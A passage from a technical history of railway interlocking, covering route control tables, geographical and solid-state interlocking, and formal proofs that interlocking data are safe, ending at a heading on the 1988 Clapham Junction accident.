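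An interlocking also accepts the wrong route if it is safe. From 1932, the Underground set routes at Wood Green automatically, using electrical descriptions of approaching trains. When a description was wrong, the relays set the wrong route and locked it, and a technician had to come and free it. Connor says this happened so often that the Underground stationed a technician there permanently. From 1940 a supervisor could release the route himself after a time delay.

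### Twelve routes in one table

A designer working with whole routes needs a list of the conditions for each. A control table provides this, with a row for each route instead of the row for each lever in the five-lever junction's locking sheet. Pachl gives a table for a small junction where a single line leaves a double line. Routes are named by their entrance signal and the track they lead to, so 11-B1 runs from signal 11 to track B1. Each row lists the positions of five sets of points and the other routes that the route locks out. A full table would also cover track circuits and the conditions for releasing the route.

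Grouping the twelve routes by their points leaves six paths, each with one route in either direction:

| Path | Routes | Points 1 and 2 | Points 3 and 4 | Points 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to B1 | 11-B1, 12-A1 | normal | normal | not used |
| A1 to B2 | 11-B2, 22-A1 | normal | reversed | normal |
| A1 to C | 11-C, 32-A1 | normal | reversed | reversed |
| A2 to B1 | 21-B1, 12-A2 | reversed | normal | not used |
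| A2 to B2 | 21-B2, 22-A2 | normal | normal | normal |
| A2 to C | 21-C, 32-A2 | normal | normal | reversed |

Twelve routes make 66 pairs. Six paths make 15 pairs, and in 13 of these the two paths need some points in opposite positions. Each pair of paths covers four pairs of routes, so the points alone exclude 52 pairs of routes. The other two pairs of paths combine A1 to B1 with either A2 to B2 or A2 to C. The paths in each pair have no conflicting point positions and share no track, so there are eight pairs in which trains can use both routes at the same time.

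The remaining six pairs are the two directions of each path. Like the opposing routes in the first section, the two routes in each pair need the points in the same positions, so each pair needs an explicit lock. An error in one of these six locks is much more serious than an error in one of the other 52, where the points would still prevent the conflict.

Conflict between routes is symmetric, for the same reason that a lock between two levers has a reciprocal, so each of the 58 conflicts should appear twice in the table, once in each route's row. The table has the expected 116 entries, so counting them does not reveal the error, but checking each entry against its partner does. The row for 12-A1 lists "11-A1", a route that has no row. Signal 11 admits trains coming from the A side, so it cannot lead to track A1. The row for 11-B1 lists 12-A1, but the row for 12-A1 does not list 11-B1. "11-A1"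 is almost certainly a misprint for 11-B1, and correcting it makes the whole table symmetric.

The misprint affects one of the six dangerous pairs. If a designer built each route's circuit from its own row as printed, the interlocking would refuse 11-B1 when 12-A1 was already set. But if 11-B1 was set first, it would accept 12-A1, because the only opposing route listed in the 12-A1 row is 11-A1, which does not exist. Two trains could then have clear signals towards each other on one track. A designer would probably notice the mistake when they found no relay for 11-A1, and the table is only an example from a textbook. Still, this is the same kind of fault as the extra notch in Taylor's lever frame, which passed a test in one order and failed in the other.

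A symmetry check cannot find a conflict missing from both rows. To find one, someone has to work out from the track layout which routes ought to conflict, as in the grouping above. This soon becomes laborious. The relay interlocking that opened at York in 1951 had 825 routes, which make 339,900 pairs.

### Searching the track instead

In relay interlockings built from a control table, every layout has its own wiring, which engineers call free-wired. Geographical interlocking avoids most of that work. The manufacturer builds a standard box of relays for each kind of track element, such as a set of points or a signal. Engineers connect the boxes with cables in the same pattern as the track, and the connected boxes form the circuit for that layout. ("Geographic data" in solid-state interlocking means something else, the rules for one layout that a general program reads.)

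Suppose an operator asks for the route from signal 11 to C on Pachl's junction. A search current starts from the box for signal 11 and follows the cables as a train would follow the rails:

1. At the points leading across to the other track, it splits. One branch runs on to B1 and the other crosses over.
2. At points 5, the branch that crossed over splits again, towards B2 and C.
3. The branch that reaches C meets the exit the operator has marked, and a response current returns along it to signal 11.
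4. The branches to B1 and B2 disappear, leaving one path and the position of each set of points on it.

If the operator then requests 32-A1, the opposite direction, the new search reaches elements that the existing route already holds, so the interlocking refuses the request. This check doesn't rely on a written list of conflicting routes, which could contain misprints.

Points on the route also send a current through the cable for the track that diverges from them, to check for something that protects the train's flank, such as a signal at stop or points set to turn a vehicle away. The route can be completed only when a positive reply comes back. Where a track has no protective element, engineers have to add a dummy one to return the reply, or program the points not to send this current. This design follows the closed circuit principle, since the absence of a reply is treated as a lack of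 protection.

The layout does not determine every rule. Where two paths connect the same entrance and exit, additional rules determine which one is used. Some railways let two shunting movements enter a long track from opposite ends at the same time, while others forbid it, and engineers have to arrange the exit elements to suit. Special plugs adjust the standard boxes for such cases. The designer has far fewer entries to check than in a table, but comparing two rows would not reveal a wrong plug or a cable that doesn't match the track.

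## Solid-state interlocking, 1985 to today

Geographical interlocking saved the designer work, but a large signal box still needed rooms full of relays, which were labour-intensive to make. The rooms were expensive to maintain, and their wiring was difficult to alter. According to Rail Engineer's *Forty years of Solid State Interlocking* (2025), relays were expected to cost more and become hard to obtain as the rest of industry moved to solid-state electronics, which has no moving parts.

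British Railways tried electronic interlocking at Henley-on-Thames in the early 1960s. *Electronic Interlocking*, by Heald and Gore, describes the installation, which used no relays in the interlocking itself, although the existing levers still worked the points by hand. Microprocessors had the further advantage that engineers could store the rules for a layout in memory and change them without rewiring. *Solid state techniques for railway signalling* (Cribbens, Furniss and Ryland, 1976) reported on plans for a laboratory model. British Rail then developed the full system, Solid State Interlocking (SSI), with the signal makers GEC General Signal and Westinghouse.

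SSI first went into use in 1984 at Dingwall, in the Scottish Highlands, on lines where drivers receive permission by radio. The first SSI to control ordinary signals and points opened at Leamington Spa on 8 September 1985. Cribbens, whose team designed SSI, also gives September in *Solid-state interlocking (SSI)* (1987), though an earlier article in Rail Engineer gives August. Signalmen at first worked the installation from an entrance-exit panel like those they already knew.

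### Three processors that vote

*Safety Assurance in Interlocking Design* (Morley, 1996), a doctoral thesis at the University of Edinburgh, describes how solid-state interlocking (SSI) works. Three processors run the same program on the same data, and each compares the outputs of all three. If one differs from the other two, the system disconnects it, and the remaining two continue as long as they agree. When a technician fits a replacement, the two working processors copy their record of the railway into it before it joins the vote.

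Solid-state interlocking uses three processors so that the system can tell which one is wrong and trains can keep running. Two would be enough for safety, since the system could put every signal to stop whenever they disagreed. If two of the three fail, the interlocking shuts down and all signals go to red, according to the Australian Rail Track Corporation's maintenance standard *Solid State Interlocking (SSI)* (2005).

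Voting among the three processors protects only against faulty hardware. If the program or the data contains a mistake, all three produce the same wrong result, and the vote does not detect it.

The panel has two processors of its own, which take no part in the vote. If both fail, the panel goes dark, but the interlocking keeps working. Routes already set stay set, and drivers continue to obey the signals. The signalman cannot set more routes until a technician replaces a panel processor. The part of SSI that receives requests can therefore fail completely without making the railway unsafe.

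### Sixty-three modules and a cycle

SSI replaced most of the wiring to the track with a data cable. Boxes called trackside functional modules stand beside the line and switch power to the signals and points. They also report the state of signal lamps, points detection and track circuits. One SSI can control up to 63 modules.

The interlocking addresses the modules in turn. Its cycle has 64 slots, one for each module and one for the processor that diagnoses faults. Each slot lasts at least 9.5 milliseconds, so a cycle takes at least 608 milliseconds. In each slot the interlocking sends one command and processes one reply.

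This changes how the closed circuit principle works. In a relay interlocking, current flows through every contact for as long as the signal is clear. Once a cycle, SSI instead recalculates what each signal should show, and the module needs regular fresh commands. The interlocking's information is therefore always slightly out of date. Suppose a train enters a section just after the module there has reported. With the shortest cycle, up to 608 milliseconds pass before the next report, and up to about 608 more before the interlocking sends its next command to the signal behind the train. At 40 metres a second, the train could travel about 49 metres in that time. Morley says that SSI can work reliably with a cycle of up to 1,000 milliseconds, which would raise the distance to about 80 metres. The delay does little harm, because the points ahead of the train have been locked since the signalman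 requested the route. A lock that depended on the track circuit alone, like the one at Connington South, would have had a longer gap.

Each message carries 25 bits of data and five check bits and travels over two separate cables, so one fault on the line does not stop the system. A module puts its equipment in the most restrictive state if it receives nothing on either cable for too long or if its two internal control paths disagree. It sets a signal to red. Points have no safe position to return to, so the module stops driving them and they stay locked where they are.

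When a module stops replying, the interlocking sets all of that module's inputs to their most restrictive values, so track sections show as occupied and points as undetected. It keeps those values until communication resumes.

Fault tolerance can also hide faults. Rail Engineer describes a cable joint that lets in water and gradually corrupts more messages, while the diagnostic processor reports nothing until the link fails completely. The article is about a company that sells tools to detect such damage, and the ARTC standard describes diagnostics meant to catch corruption as it begins, though ARTC also tells its staff to measure the cables every six months.

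### One program, many railways

The program that does all this takes up about 20 kilobytes and is the same at every installation. It applies the rules for a particular layout, which are stored separately as geographic data. The processors have only two kilobytes of working memory. Most of it holds a record of the railway, including which sections are occupied, which routes are set and where the interlocking has commanded the points to lie.

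Engineers have to validate the general program only once, but every layout needs its own data. Signalling engineers can write this data without training as programmers because its language resembles the conditions in a control table. The language has tests, instructions that set a stored value, and ways to sequence them or choose between them. It has no loops, so the designers can calculate in advance the longest time any rule will take.

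Morley doubts that the data and the software are as separate as they look. He says that preparing the data is "very much like programming", and that one might as well call the data software, since they determine which routes the interlocking will allow together. SSI reduced the amount of new safety-critical code at each site but did not eliminate it, and an engineer's mistake in that code would affect all three processors.

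### Requesting route 28

Morley's example is a small layout in which three tracks from the west merge into one. The track from signal 2 meets the track from signal 4 at points 2, in track section 4. The third track joins at points 3, in section 6. The single track then runs through section 7 to signal 8. Trains can also travel west over the same rails, and signal 5 stops them at the west end of section 7.

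SSI divides each route into sub-routes. A sub-route is one path through one track section in one direction, and it is either locked or free. Route 28, from signal 2 to signal 8, needs points 2 reversed and points 3 normal, and it uses one eastbound sub-route in each of sections 4, 6 and 7.

When the signalman presses the buttons for signals 2 and 8, the program looks up the rule labelled `*Q28`. The rule begins with four tests:

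| Test | Condition | Example of what would make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| `P2 crf` | points 2 are already commanded reversed, or are free to move there | a route from signal 4 is set and needs them normal |
| `P3 cnf` | points 3 are already commanded normal, or are free to move there | a route from the third track is set and needs them reversed |
| `T4ac f` | the westbound sub-route through section 4 towards signal 2 is free | a westbound train has permission to use that track |
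| `T7ab f` | the westbound sub-route through section 7 is free | a westbound train has permission to run up to signal 5 |

"Free to move" refers to another rule in the data. Points 2 may move to reversed only if section 4 is clear and both sub-routes that use the points in the normal position are free. The program also checks that the signalman has not held them normal with the points' separate key, and that no technician has disabled them. Every route over points 2 shares this rule, so the engineer writes it only once.

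If all four tests pass, the program changes six values in its memory:

1. It marks route 28 as set.
2. It records that points 2 should be reversed and points 3 normal.
3. It locks the eastbound sub-routes through sections 4, 6 and 7.

The points start to move only during the next cycle, as the modules receive the new commands. Signal 2 has its own rule, which the program applies once a cycle. Like a relay signal circuit, the rule typically checks points detection, the sections as far as signal 8 and the signals for conflicting routes.

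The program therefore runs different tests to lock a route and to clear its signal. Suppose an eastbound train has just passed signal 2 and is still in section 4, and the signalman requests route 28 for the next train. Points 2 are already commanded reversed, so the program does not check whether section 4 is clear. All four tests pass and the route locks again. Signal 2 stays at stop until the first train is past signal 8.

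If any test fails, the program discards the whole request. If section 7 is unavailable, for example, it does not lock section 4 either, because a partly locked route would block other trains. When a request succeeds, the sections along the route light up on the signalman's panel. If they stay dark, he has to ask again later.

This all-or-nothing rule applies only to the interlocking's memory, so points can still fail to move after the program has accepted the request, as at Girard Junction. The route then stays locked with its signal at stop.

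### Why nothing may interrupt the rule

Requests wait in a queue, and the program handles at most one in each slot. It runs each rule to the end without interruption. Suppose the signalman asks for route 28 and, immediately afterwards, for a westbound route from signal 9 to signal 5. Both use section 7. The rule for route 28 runs first and locks the eastbound sub-route there. The westbound rule includes the matching test, which requires that sub-route to be free, so it fails.

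If the program switched from one rule to the other between testing and locking, both requests would find section 7 free and lock it, even though neither rule contained a mistake. Testing and locking in one indivisible step prevents this.

The timing of the cycle may weaken this protection. A request may take no more than about 20 milliseconds, because a longer one would delay the next command, and the modules would treat the gap as a broken cable. When a rule needs more time, the engineer splits it, and the remainder joins the queue as a new request. Morley points out that a conflicting request could run between the two parts. Putting the remainder at the head of the queue would prevent this, but he did not know whether SSI did so.

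### Freeing the route behind the train

The program marks route 28 as no longer set when a train enters it. If the signalman cancels the route instead, the program first searches back along the approach for a train, using a map in the geographic data, and the result determines whether the route may be cancelled. Three more rules then release the sub-routes, and the program applies each of them once a cycle:

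| Eastbound sub-route through | Becomes free when |
|---|---|
| section 4, from signal 2 | route 28 is no longer set, and section 4 is clear |
| section 6 | both eastbound sub-routes through section 4 are free, and section 6 is clear |
| section 7 | both eastbound sub-routes through section 6 are free, and section 7 is clear |

While the train is in section 4, the sub-route there stays locked. The sub-route in section 6 also stays locked, even though that section is empty, because it can't be released before the one in section 4. When the train's tail leaves section 4, the sub-route there becomes free, and the signalman can use points 2 for another train. The train is now in section 6, so the sub-routes in sections 6 and 7 stay locked. This is sectional release, with route locking ahead of the train.

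If the engineer left section 4 out of the rule for section 6, the sub-route there would become free while the train was still approaching. Points 3 could then move in front of the train. The mistake is easy to make because each rule looks sensible by itself, and section 6 is clear at that moment.

The request rules rely on the release rules being right. A westbound train that leaves the single track towards signal 2 locks sub-routes through both section 6 and section 4, but the rule for route 28 tests only the sub-route in section 4. That is enough because the release rules always free section 6 first, so if section 4 is free, section 6 must be too. If a westbound train is heading for signal 4 instead, it holds points 2 normal and the first test fails. Leaving out the extra tests makes the data shorter, but nobody can tell from the request rule alone that it is safe.

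As printed, Morley's rules share the weakness of sequence locking described earlier. If the train is entirely in section 4 and briefly loses contact with the rails, the section shows as clear and its sub-route becomes free. The sub-routes in sections 6 and 7 then become free too, probably within a cycle or two, because those sections are empty, and the whole route ahead of the train is unlocked. Morley simplified his examples, and a designer could add the usual short delay before release, because SSI records how long each section has been in its present state, up to 254 seconds.

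The opposite fault, a track circuit that shows an empty section as occupied, keeps the route locked. Older interlockings often let staff release the route by hand. ARTC says that SSI does not allow this, so staff must repair the track circuit and meanwhile move trains under written rules.

### What a restarted interlocking may assume

The rules above depend on what the interlocking remembers, and a power failure may erase it. When SSI starts, it compares the memories of its three processors and chooses one of three procedures:

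| Start-up | When SSI uses it | What it keeps | How normal working resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode 1 | when it first receives power | nothing | after a delay, a technician enables it |
| Mode 2 | after a short power failure | restrictions that technicians had applied | automatically, once all trains have had time to stop |
| Mode 3 | after a short power failure | those restrictions and the status of routes | immediately |

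In every mode, the rest of the memory returns to a predetermined safe configuration. In mode 1, the interlocking also commands all trackside equipment to its safe state and refuses route requests.

The modes differ because some facts are easier to recover than others. Track circuits and points detection report again within a cycle, showing where trains are and how the points lie. These reports don't show whether a train is still moving on a permission the interlocking gave before the failure, so in mode 2 the interlocking waits until any such train must have stopped, as it does in approach locking. Mode 3 needs no wait, presumably because the interlocking still has a record of the routes it had set and can keep them locked.

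A technician may bar a route because people are working on the line. The interlocking cannot recover that restriction from track equipment, and it has no other way to detect the workers. ARTC's procedure after a complete shutdown relies on a written log. The interlocking waits four minutes, and before enabling it, the technician must re-enter by hand every restriction that was in force when it failed.

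The restrictions ARTC lists for technicians to apply include barring a route, disabling points and making a section show as occupied. All of them make the interlocking more restrictive, so applying one by mistake delays trains. Failing to reapply one after a restart is dangerous, and the railway has only the log and the technician's care to prevent it.

### How much of it is still running

Forty years after Leamington Spa, SSI is still in widespread use, but nobody seems to have an exact count. At an anniversary lunch in 2025, the engineer John Slinn said 600 interlockings were still in service around the world, with over 50,000 trackside modules and associated equipment. At 63 modules each, 50,000 modules would need at least 794 interlockings, so the larger figure may include modules that newer interlockings control. Rail Engineer's earlier article, written around 2020, gave over 450 sites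 in Great Britain, about 45 per cent of the country's interlockings, and another 1,000 systems abroad. Replacement alone is unlikely to explain a fall from 1,450 to 600 in about five years, so the two totals probably cover different things.

Slinn also estimated that if railways replaced a tenth of their remaining SSIs every year, a fifth would still be running in 2040. The arithmetic is right, since 0.9^15 is about 0.21.

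The limit of 63 modules became SSI's main inconvenience. A large station needed several interlockings, which had to exchange messages to set any route that crossed from one to another. SSI's successors, Alstom's Smartlock and Siemens's Westlock, raised the limit but kept the data language and trackside equipment, so a railway could replace the processors without rewriting its rules or refitting the line.

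Continuity has also kept competitors out. According to ORR's *Signalling market study* (2021), only the companies that inherited the rights to SSI may build on its design. Siemens, Alstom and their predecessors had made 97 per cent of the electronic interlockings installed in Britain since 1990. Other designs arrived from 2000, including a Siemens system at Bournemouth in 2002 and a Hitachi one between Ferriby and Gilberdyke in 2018, but few projects used them. ORR found that Network Rail's regional teams were reluctant to leave SSI technology because of difficulties on past projects, and that some tender documents specified an incumbent's product by name. The teams' reluctance was reasonable, since a familiar system with data that engineers know how to check carries less risk than a new one. But ORR was concerned that if this continued, no third supplier could grow enough to challenge Siemens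 and Alstom.

### Interlocking on ordinary computers

Outside Britain, electronic interlockings have continued to replace older equipment. In 2026 Dadar station in Mumbai changed from a 1992 panel interlocking to a Siemens Westrace system with 103 routes, according to Free Press Journal's *Mumbai’s Dadar Railway Station Gets Advanced Electronic Interlocking System After 34 Years*. Older electronic systems are also wearing out. IO+'s *New system aims to make railways around Rotterdam safer* (2026) reports that the railways around Rotterdam and Schiedam replaced an electronic interlocking that had run for almost thirty years with one based on industrial controllers. Engineers built the new system beside the old one and tested it extensively before switching over.

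The larger change is that the logic no longer needs special computers or a building near the track. Steffens and Valvoda describe an architecture that separates the interlocking logic from the controllers for signals and points, and connects the two over a standard data network. The logic can then run on ordinary commercial computers in a distant data centre. Siemens and the Austrian railway ÖBB put the first such system into operation at Achau station in 2020 (Global Railway Review, *ÖBB and Siemens Mobility first digital interlocking architecture in operation*, 2020). In a Siemens presentation, *Interlocking in the Cloud* (2024), Steffens claims 100 per cent availability after four years. This is the maker's own figure, and availability measures how much of the time a system was working, not whether it ever gave an unsafe permission.

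Siemens Mobility now proposes that one data centre could hold the interlockings of an entire country. This would make spare parts and changes easier to manage, and would remove many of the boundaries across which SSIs had to exchange messages. When an SSI shuts down, the signals in its area go to red and staff there move trains by written rules, which is risky. But a national shutdown would require this across the whole country at once. Siemens would run copies in separate places, so that one site can fail without stopping the railway.

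Some railways are removing the signals as well. In 2026 Great Northern trains between Welwyn and Hitchin began using signalling displayed in the driver's cab, the first on the East Coast Main Line, according to Network Rail's *East Coast digital milestone signals a new era* (2026). The system sends each train permission to proceed and a speed limit by radio, and an on-board computer enforces both. ORR says the interlocking remains the safety-critical core of such a system and keeps much of its conventional function, so it must still check that a route is available and lock it before any train receives permission to use it.

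## Proving that an interlocking's data are safe

An engineer still has to show that the data for each layout are right, wherever the logic runs. According to Morley, British engineers in the 1990s read the data against the control tables, then tested the data at length in the design office and again on site. The tests found mistakes but could not show that none remained.

Testing worked for lever frames because a locking sheet is mostly a list of pairs, and a tester can try each pair in both orders. In solid-state interlocking (SSI), the effect of a request depends on many values in memory at once, so a complete test would have to cover every state the machine can reach.

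Groote analysed the interlocking at Hoorn-Kersenboogerd in the Netherlands and estimated that it has between 10^30 and 10^500 reachable states. The lower figure comes from about 100 inputs with two possible values each, since 2^100 is roughly 10^30. A computer that checked a billion states a second would take about 30 trillion years to get through 10^30 of them. An SSI receives up to 512 such inputs per cycle.

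### From one safe state to the next

Ingleby and Mitchell, in research for British Rail, sought to prove an interlocking safe without first working out which states it can reach. They described the interlocking as a state machine with a next-state function, ν. If the machine is in state *s* and receives input *i*, which may be a signalman's request or a report from the track, it moves to state ν(*s*, *i*). They then set out to show that for every *s* and every *i*:

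safe(*s*) implies safe(ν(*s*, *i*))

"Safe" has to be a preserved predicate, in the sense used in the first section. The condition covers every safe state, reachable or not. Ingleby and Mitchell still checked it by listing states, but they limited the search by dividing the layout into separate localities.

Morley used the same condition but took the data one rule at a time. For each rule, he assumed that the state before it was safe, worked out what the rule changed, and showed that the state afterwards was safe too. He defined "safe" by three properties:

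1. In each track section, at most one sub-route is locked.
2. Whenever a route is set, all its sub-routes are locked.
3. Whenever a sub-route over points is locked, the interlocking has commanded those points to the position the sub-route needs.

Together these mean two conflicting routes can never both be set, because they would need different sub-routes locked in some section at the same time. Morley assumed nothing about how trains move. In his model any track circuit can change at any moment, so the proof also holds when faulty circuits show trains appearing and vanishing at random.

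### One rule that passes and one that fails

West of the layout in the previous section, a single track divides at points 1, in section 1, into the tracks to signals 2 and 4. Route 02 runs east from signal 0, over points 1 reversed and through section 2, to signal 2. Its rule requires that points 1 are already reversed or free to be reversed, and that the opposing westbound sub-routes through sections 1 and 2 are both free. If all three tests pass, the program marks the route as set, commands points 1 to the reversed position and locks the eastbound sub-routes through the two sections.

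Suppose the three properties hold before the rule runs. Only the values it changes could break them, which leaves four things to check:

| What must hold afterwards | Why it does |
|---|---|
| Section 2 has only one locked sub-route | It has two sub-routes, and the rule has just found the westbound one free |
| Section 1 has only one locked sub-route | The rule found one of the other three free. The remaining two need points 1 normal. If the points had to move, the program has tested both; if the points were already reversed, property 3 means neither was locked |
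| Points 1 agree with the locked sub-route | The rule commands them reversed, as that sub-route needs |
| Route 02 has all its sub-routes locked | The rule locks both |

The second row uses property 3 to prove property 1, so the three have to go through the proof together.

Now suppose the engineer leaves out the test on section 2. Route 51 is set for a westbound train, from signal 5 through sections 6, 4 and 2 to signal 1. All three properties hold. The signalman requests route 02, and with points 1 free to move, both remaining tests pass. The rule locks the eastbound sub-route through section 2 while the westbound one is still locked, so two routes lead trains towards each other over the same rails. The route locking has failed, although the separate signal rules might still keep one of the signals at stop.

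A tester who set route 02 first and then tried route 51 would miss this, because the rule for route 51 also tests section 2 and would refuse. Taylor's lever frame had the same fault, where one order passed and the other failed. The proof catches it because the first row of the table loses its only reason, and the proof stops at the faulty rule and the section concerned.

The same method checks the release rules. The sub-route through section 2 should become free when section 2 is clear and the eastbound sub-route through section 1, which the data call `T1ca`, is free. If route 02 is still set, property 2 means that `T1ca` is locked, so the rule cannot free the sub-route through section 2. In Morley's example, an engineer types `T1ac`, the westbound sub-route, by mistake. `T1ac` is normally free while route 02 is set, so the program would free the sub-route through section 2 before the train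 arrived, and the proof again fails, this time on property 2.

### A correct rule that would not pass

The rule for route 28 in the previous section is correct, but the three properties are not enough to prove it. The rule relies on the release rules freeing section 6 before section 4, instead of testing the westbound sub-route through section 6.

None of the three properties specifies that order. A state in which the westbound sub-route is locked in section 6 but free in section 4 satisfies all three, and from that state the rule for route 28 would lock two sub-routes in section 6. The interlocking can't reach that state if its release rules are right, but the proof still has to cover it.

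The same problem arose with "at most one signal is clear" in the four-row table in the first section, and the remedy is the same. Morley strengthened property 2 to also require that the westbound sub-route through section 6 is free whenever both westbound sub-routes through section 4 are free. Each release rule must then preserve the stronger property, so the proof checks the designer's unstated reason for leaving out a test.

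A proof can fail even when the data are correct, because the property may be too weak or the automatic procedure may have missed a proof that exists. Somebody then has to find out why it failed.

### Counting rules instead of states

Morley automated these checks in HOL, a theorem prover, which accepts a conclusion only if it follows by the rules of logic. He had earlier written a program that listed every reachable state and checked each one, leaving out the track circuits to keep the number down. The table gives approximate times for both on the same workstation:

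| Layout | Reachable states | Listing and checking every state | Proving every rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | 5,072 | 9 seconds | 6 minutes |
| East-West | 165,856 | 18 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Forest Loop | 695,552 | 2 hours 56 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Thornton Junction | 1,373,532 | 8 hours 2 minutes | 26 minutes |

The largest layout has about 270 times as many states as the smallest, and its proof takes about four times as long. Thornton Junction is still only about a third the size of a real installation. Morley guessed that Leamington Spa has 10^21 reachable states even without the track circuits, which is too many to list. He then applied the prover to Leamington Spa's route data, which included overlaps that his small examples had left out, and he had to strengthen the properties again.

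Proof time grows faster than the number of rules, because a larger layout also has more properties that each rule must preserve. Morley estimated that the time grows roughly with the square of the layout's size, or somewhat faster. Splitting the properties geographically cut the time for the route rules at Thornton Junction by a fifth.

### A proof that checked a definition against itself

The value of such a proof depends on where its properties come from. Before Morley, Wong used a theorem prover to generate control tables from a track plan. He then modelled the railway as a state machine that followed the signalling rules, and proved that no two conflicting routes could be set at the same time. Morley calls the result "somewhat vacuous", because Wong used the same definition of conflict to build the rules and to state the property.

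Suppose the designer of an interlocking for Pachl's twelve-route junction defines conflicting routes as those that need some points in opposite positions. This definition finds 52 of the 58 conflicting pairs but misses the six whose routes run in opposite directions over the same path. An interlocking built from it would let two trains meet head-on, yet a proof that conflicting routes are never set together would succeed if it used the same definition.

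Morley's properties are less exposed to this. The first follows from the names of the sub-routes. For the other two, he copied the sub-routes of each route and the points they need from the track plan, without using the data he wanted to check. A mistake in the data would go undetected only if the copy contained the same mistake. That could still happen if one person prepared both and misread the plan, and Morley accepts that the copy has to be taken "on trust".

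Carelessly written properties can also contradict each other. Then no state is safe, and every rule passes because there is no safe state for the proof to start from. Morley's properties avoid this, since a railway with no routes set and all sub-routes free satisfies them all.

### A route that crosses two interlockings

Where a layout needs several SSIs, some routes begin in one interlocking and end in another. Neither can read the other's memory, so they have to agree by exchanging messages. In Morley's example, a train is to run from signal 7, which belongs to the interlocking East, to signal 5, which belongs to West:

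1. The signalman requests the route. If East's half is available, East starts a timer and sends West a request. It locks nothing yet.
2. If West's half is available, West locks it and sends an acknowledgement.
3. If the acknowledgement arrives before East's timer runs out, East locks its own half. It can then clear signal 7 in the usual way.
4. When the route has cleared as far as the boundary, East sends West a cancellation.
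5. West releases its half without checking any conditions on the track, and acknowledges.
6. East stops sending cancellations.

British Rail's guide to preparing the data required that half a route never be set by itself. Morley narrowed this requirement, because only one of the halves is dangerous to set alone. If West's half is locked and East's is not, signal 7 stays at stop and West's track is locked unnecessarily. If East's half is locked and West's is not, signal 7 can clear while West moves its points for another train. The train from signal 7 would then reach points set against it and probably derail. A head-on collision is less likely, because the signals also depend on information about opposing signals, which the interlockings exchange continuously.

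West locks first and releases last, so in normal working its half is locked whenever East's is, and only the harmless case occurs.

This holds only if each message takes effect promptly and once. SSI's general program sends every request twice in case the link loses one, and an incoming request joins a queue behind any others. Morley modelled the two interlockings in a process algebra, a notation for systems that exchange messages, and found that delays could leave only East's half locked. The six steps would permit this sequence, for example:

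1. A train has gone through, and East sends its cancellation more than once. One copy is held up.
2. West acts on another copy, releases its half and acknowledges.
3. The signalman requests the route for the next train. Both halves lock and signal 7 clears.
4. The late copy arrives, and West releases its half again.

Nothing causes East to put signal 7 back to stop. West has followed step 5, because the message identifies the route to cancel but not the train it was meant for.

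Morley first gave each interlocking an additional timer, so that it discards messages that arrive too late. This was not enough when the link could also lose and duplicate messages, so he made the receiver filter out duplicates. He proved that with these changes the protocol cannot by itself produce the dangerous state. The changes would require only minor alterations to SSI's general program and have almost no effect on speed. He could not say how likely the fault was on a working railway, and gave that as a reason for studying it formally.

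The protocol is split between the geographic data and the general program, so checking either one alone would not have found the flaw.

### Provers on railway data

Other railways turned the problem into a single logical formula. Engineers translate the interlocking's program and the safety property into true-or-false statements, then use a solver to check whether any combination of truth values satisfies the program but violates the property. If none does, the property holds. According to Morley, Stålmarck's method for this, which the Swedish railways used, could handle formulas with more than 100,000 logical connectives. Groote used the same method at Hoorn-Kersenboogerd. A property that covers several cycles needs a copy of the program for each cycle. One of the Dutch properties covered 21 seconds, so Groote had to simplify the treatment of time.

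SafeCap, a tool from Newcastle University, uses proof to check British SSI data in the form signalling engineers already write. *Automated formal verification of railway signalling interlockings* (Iliasov and Taylor, 2019) describes how the tool converts the data into a state machine and tries to prove that each rule respects a set of signalling principles. By 2019 the tool covered six principles, including that points stay locked while a train is on them, while a sub-route or route needs them, and when they lie ahead of a train in its route.

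In trials on data from several British station areas, SafeCap found two known errors that would have let points move under a train, both in versions of the data that were not in service. It also found more than ten deliberately planted errors. Iliasov and Taylor do not say how many were planted, so the trials show that SafeCap catches real kinds of mistake but not how many it misses. SafeCap also marked places where the data were safe but so complicated that a later change could easily introduce an error.

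The difficulty with route 28 also arises in SafeCap. When SafeCap checks only the principle that points must not move under a train, it reports errors in safe data. The remedy is to add a lemma, for example that points always agree with any locked overlap, and prove it separately.

Usually, one person designs the control tables and another checks them, a second pair does the same for the data, and then a tester and a final reviewer examine the work. Anyone after the first designer can send it back. Iliasov and Taylor say automatic checking with their tool, SafeCap, takes minutes instead of weeks. They expected it to save 5 to 10 per cent of the cost at first, and 30 to 50 per cent if it replaced some of the manual checks. These savings are forecasts by people promoting the tool. In 2019 engineers used its results only as advice, and replacing a supplier's own checks would have required certifying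 SafeCap under the European standard for railway software.

### What the proof leaves open

A proof covers only the properties that someone wrote down. Morley gives an example of a release rule that tests the track circuit of section 1 when it should test that of section 2. The rule would free the sub-route through section 2 with a train still there, but the proof passes because none of his three properties involves a track circuit. To catch such errors, he relied on a simpler check that every release rule tests the section it frees. Checks like this caught most of the mistakes in his sample data, and only one error that had not been planted deliberately reached the proof.

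The three properties also do not cover approach locking. If a signalman cancels route 02 in front of an express, sections 1 and 2 are still clear, so the release rules free both sub-routes and points 1 can move, yet all three properties hold throughout. Morley's model lets a route be cancelled at any time, and the conditions for cancelling one need a separate proof, as do the rules that keep a signal at stop until its route is locked.

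In *Techniques for modelling and verifying railway interlockings* (2014), James, Moller and colleagues include trains in their model and define safety as two trains never occupying the same track, a train never entering points set against it, and points never moving under a train. Their main example, based on Langley station west of London, has 49 tracks, 16 signals and 16 sets of points. Real signalling rules are confidential, so they wrote the control table themselves, and their industrial partner confirmed that it was realistic.

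Trains greatly increase the number of states, so James and colleagues reduce it before the search begins. They prove that checking a limited number of trains is enough to cover any number, divide the layout into smaller ones that can be checked separately, and merge tracks where this doesn't affect safety. They also assume that track equipment never fails, that it responds at once, that every train is shorter than any track section, and that no train overruns a red signal by more than one section. As earlier sections described, the sand on the rails at Cowan broke the first assumption, and the delay in SSI's cycle breaks the second.

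Morley's proof also depends on his own description of what each instruction in the data language does. SSI runs a compiled version of the data, so a fault in the compiler or in the general program could make the interlocking behave differently from the rules he proved. None of these proofs covers anything beyond the interlocking's inputs and outputs. If someone has wired a track circuit to the wrong input, the program will apply correct rules to wrong information about the railway.

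## Accidents on interlocked railways

The four accidents below happened on lines that had the right equipment, whereas the railways at Armagh and Hawes Junction had not installed the devices that could have prevented the collisions there. An interlocking with sound rules can still fail to prevent an accident if its information about the track is false, if staff use a permitted way round it, or if engineers change it during alterations or repairs. In three of the four accidents, an alteration made the information false.

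### Clapham Junction, 1988

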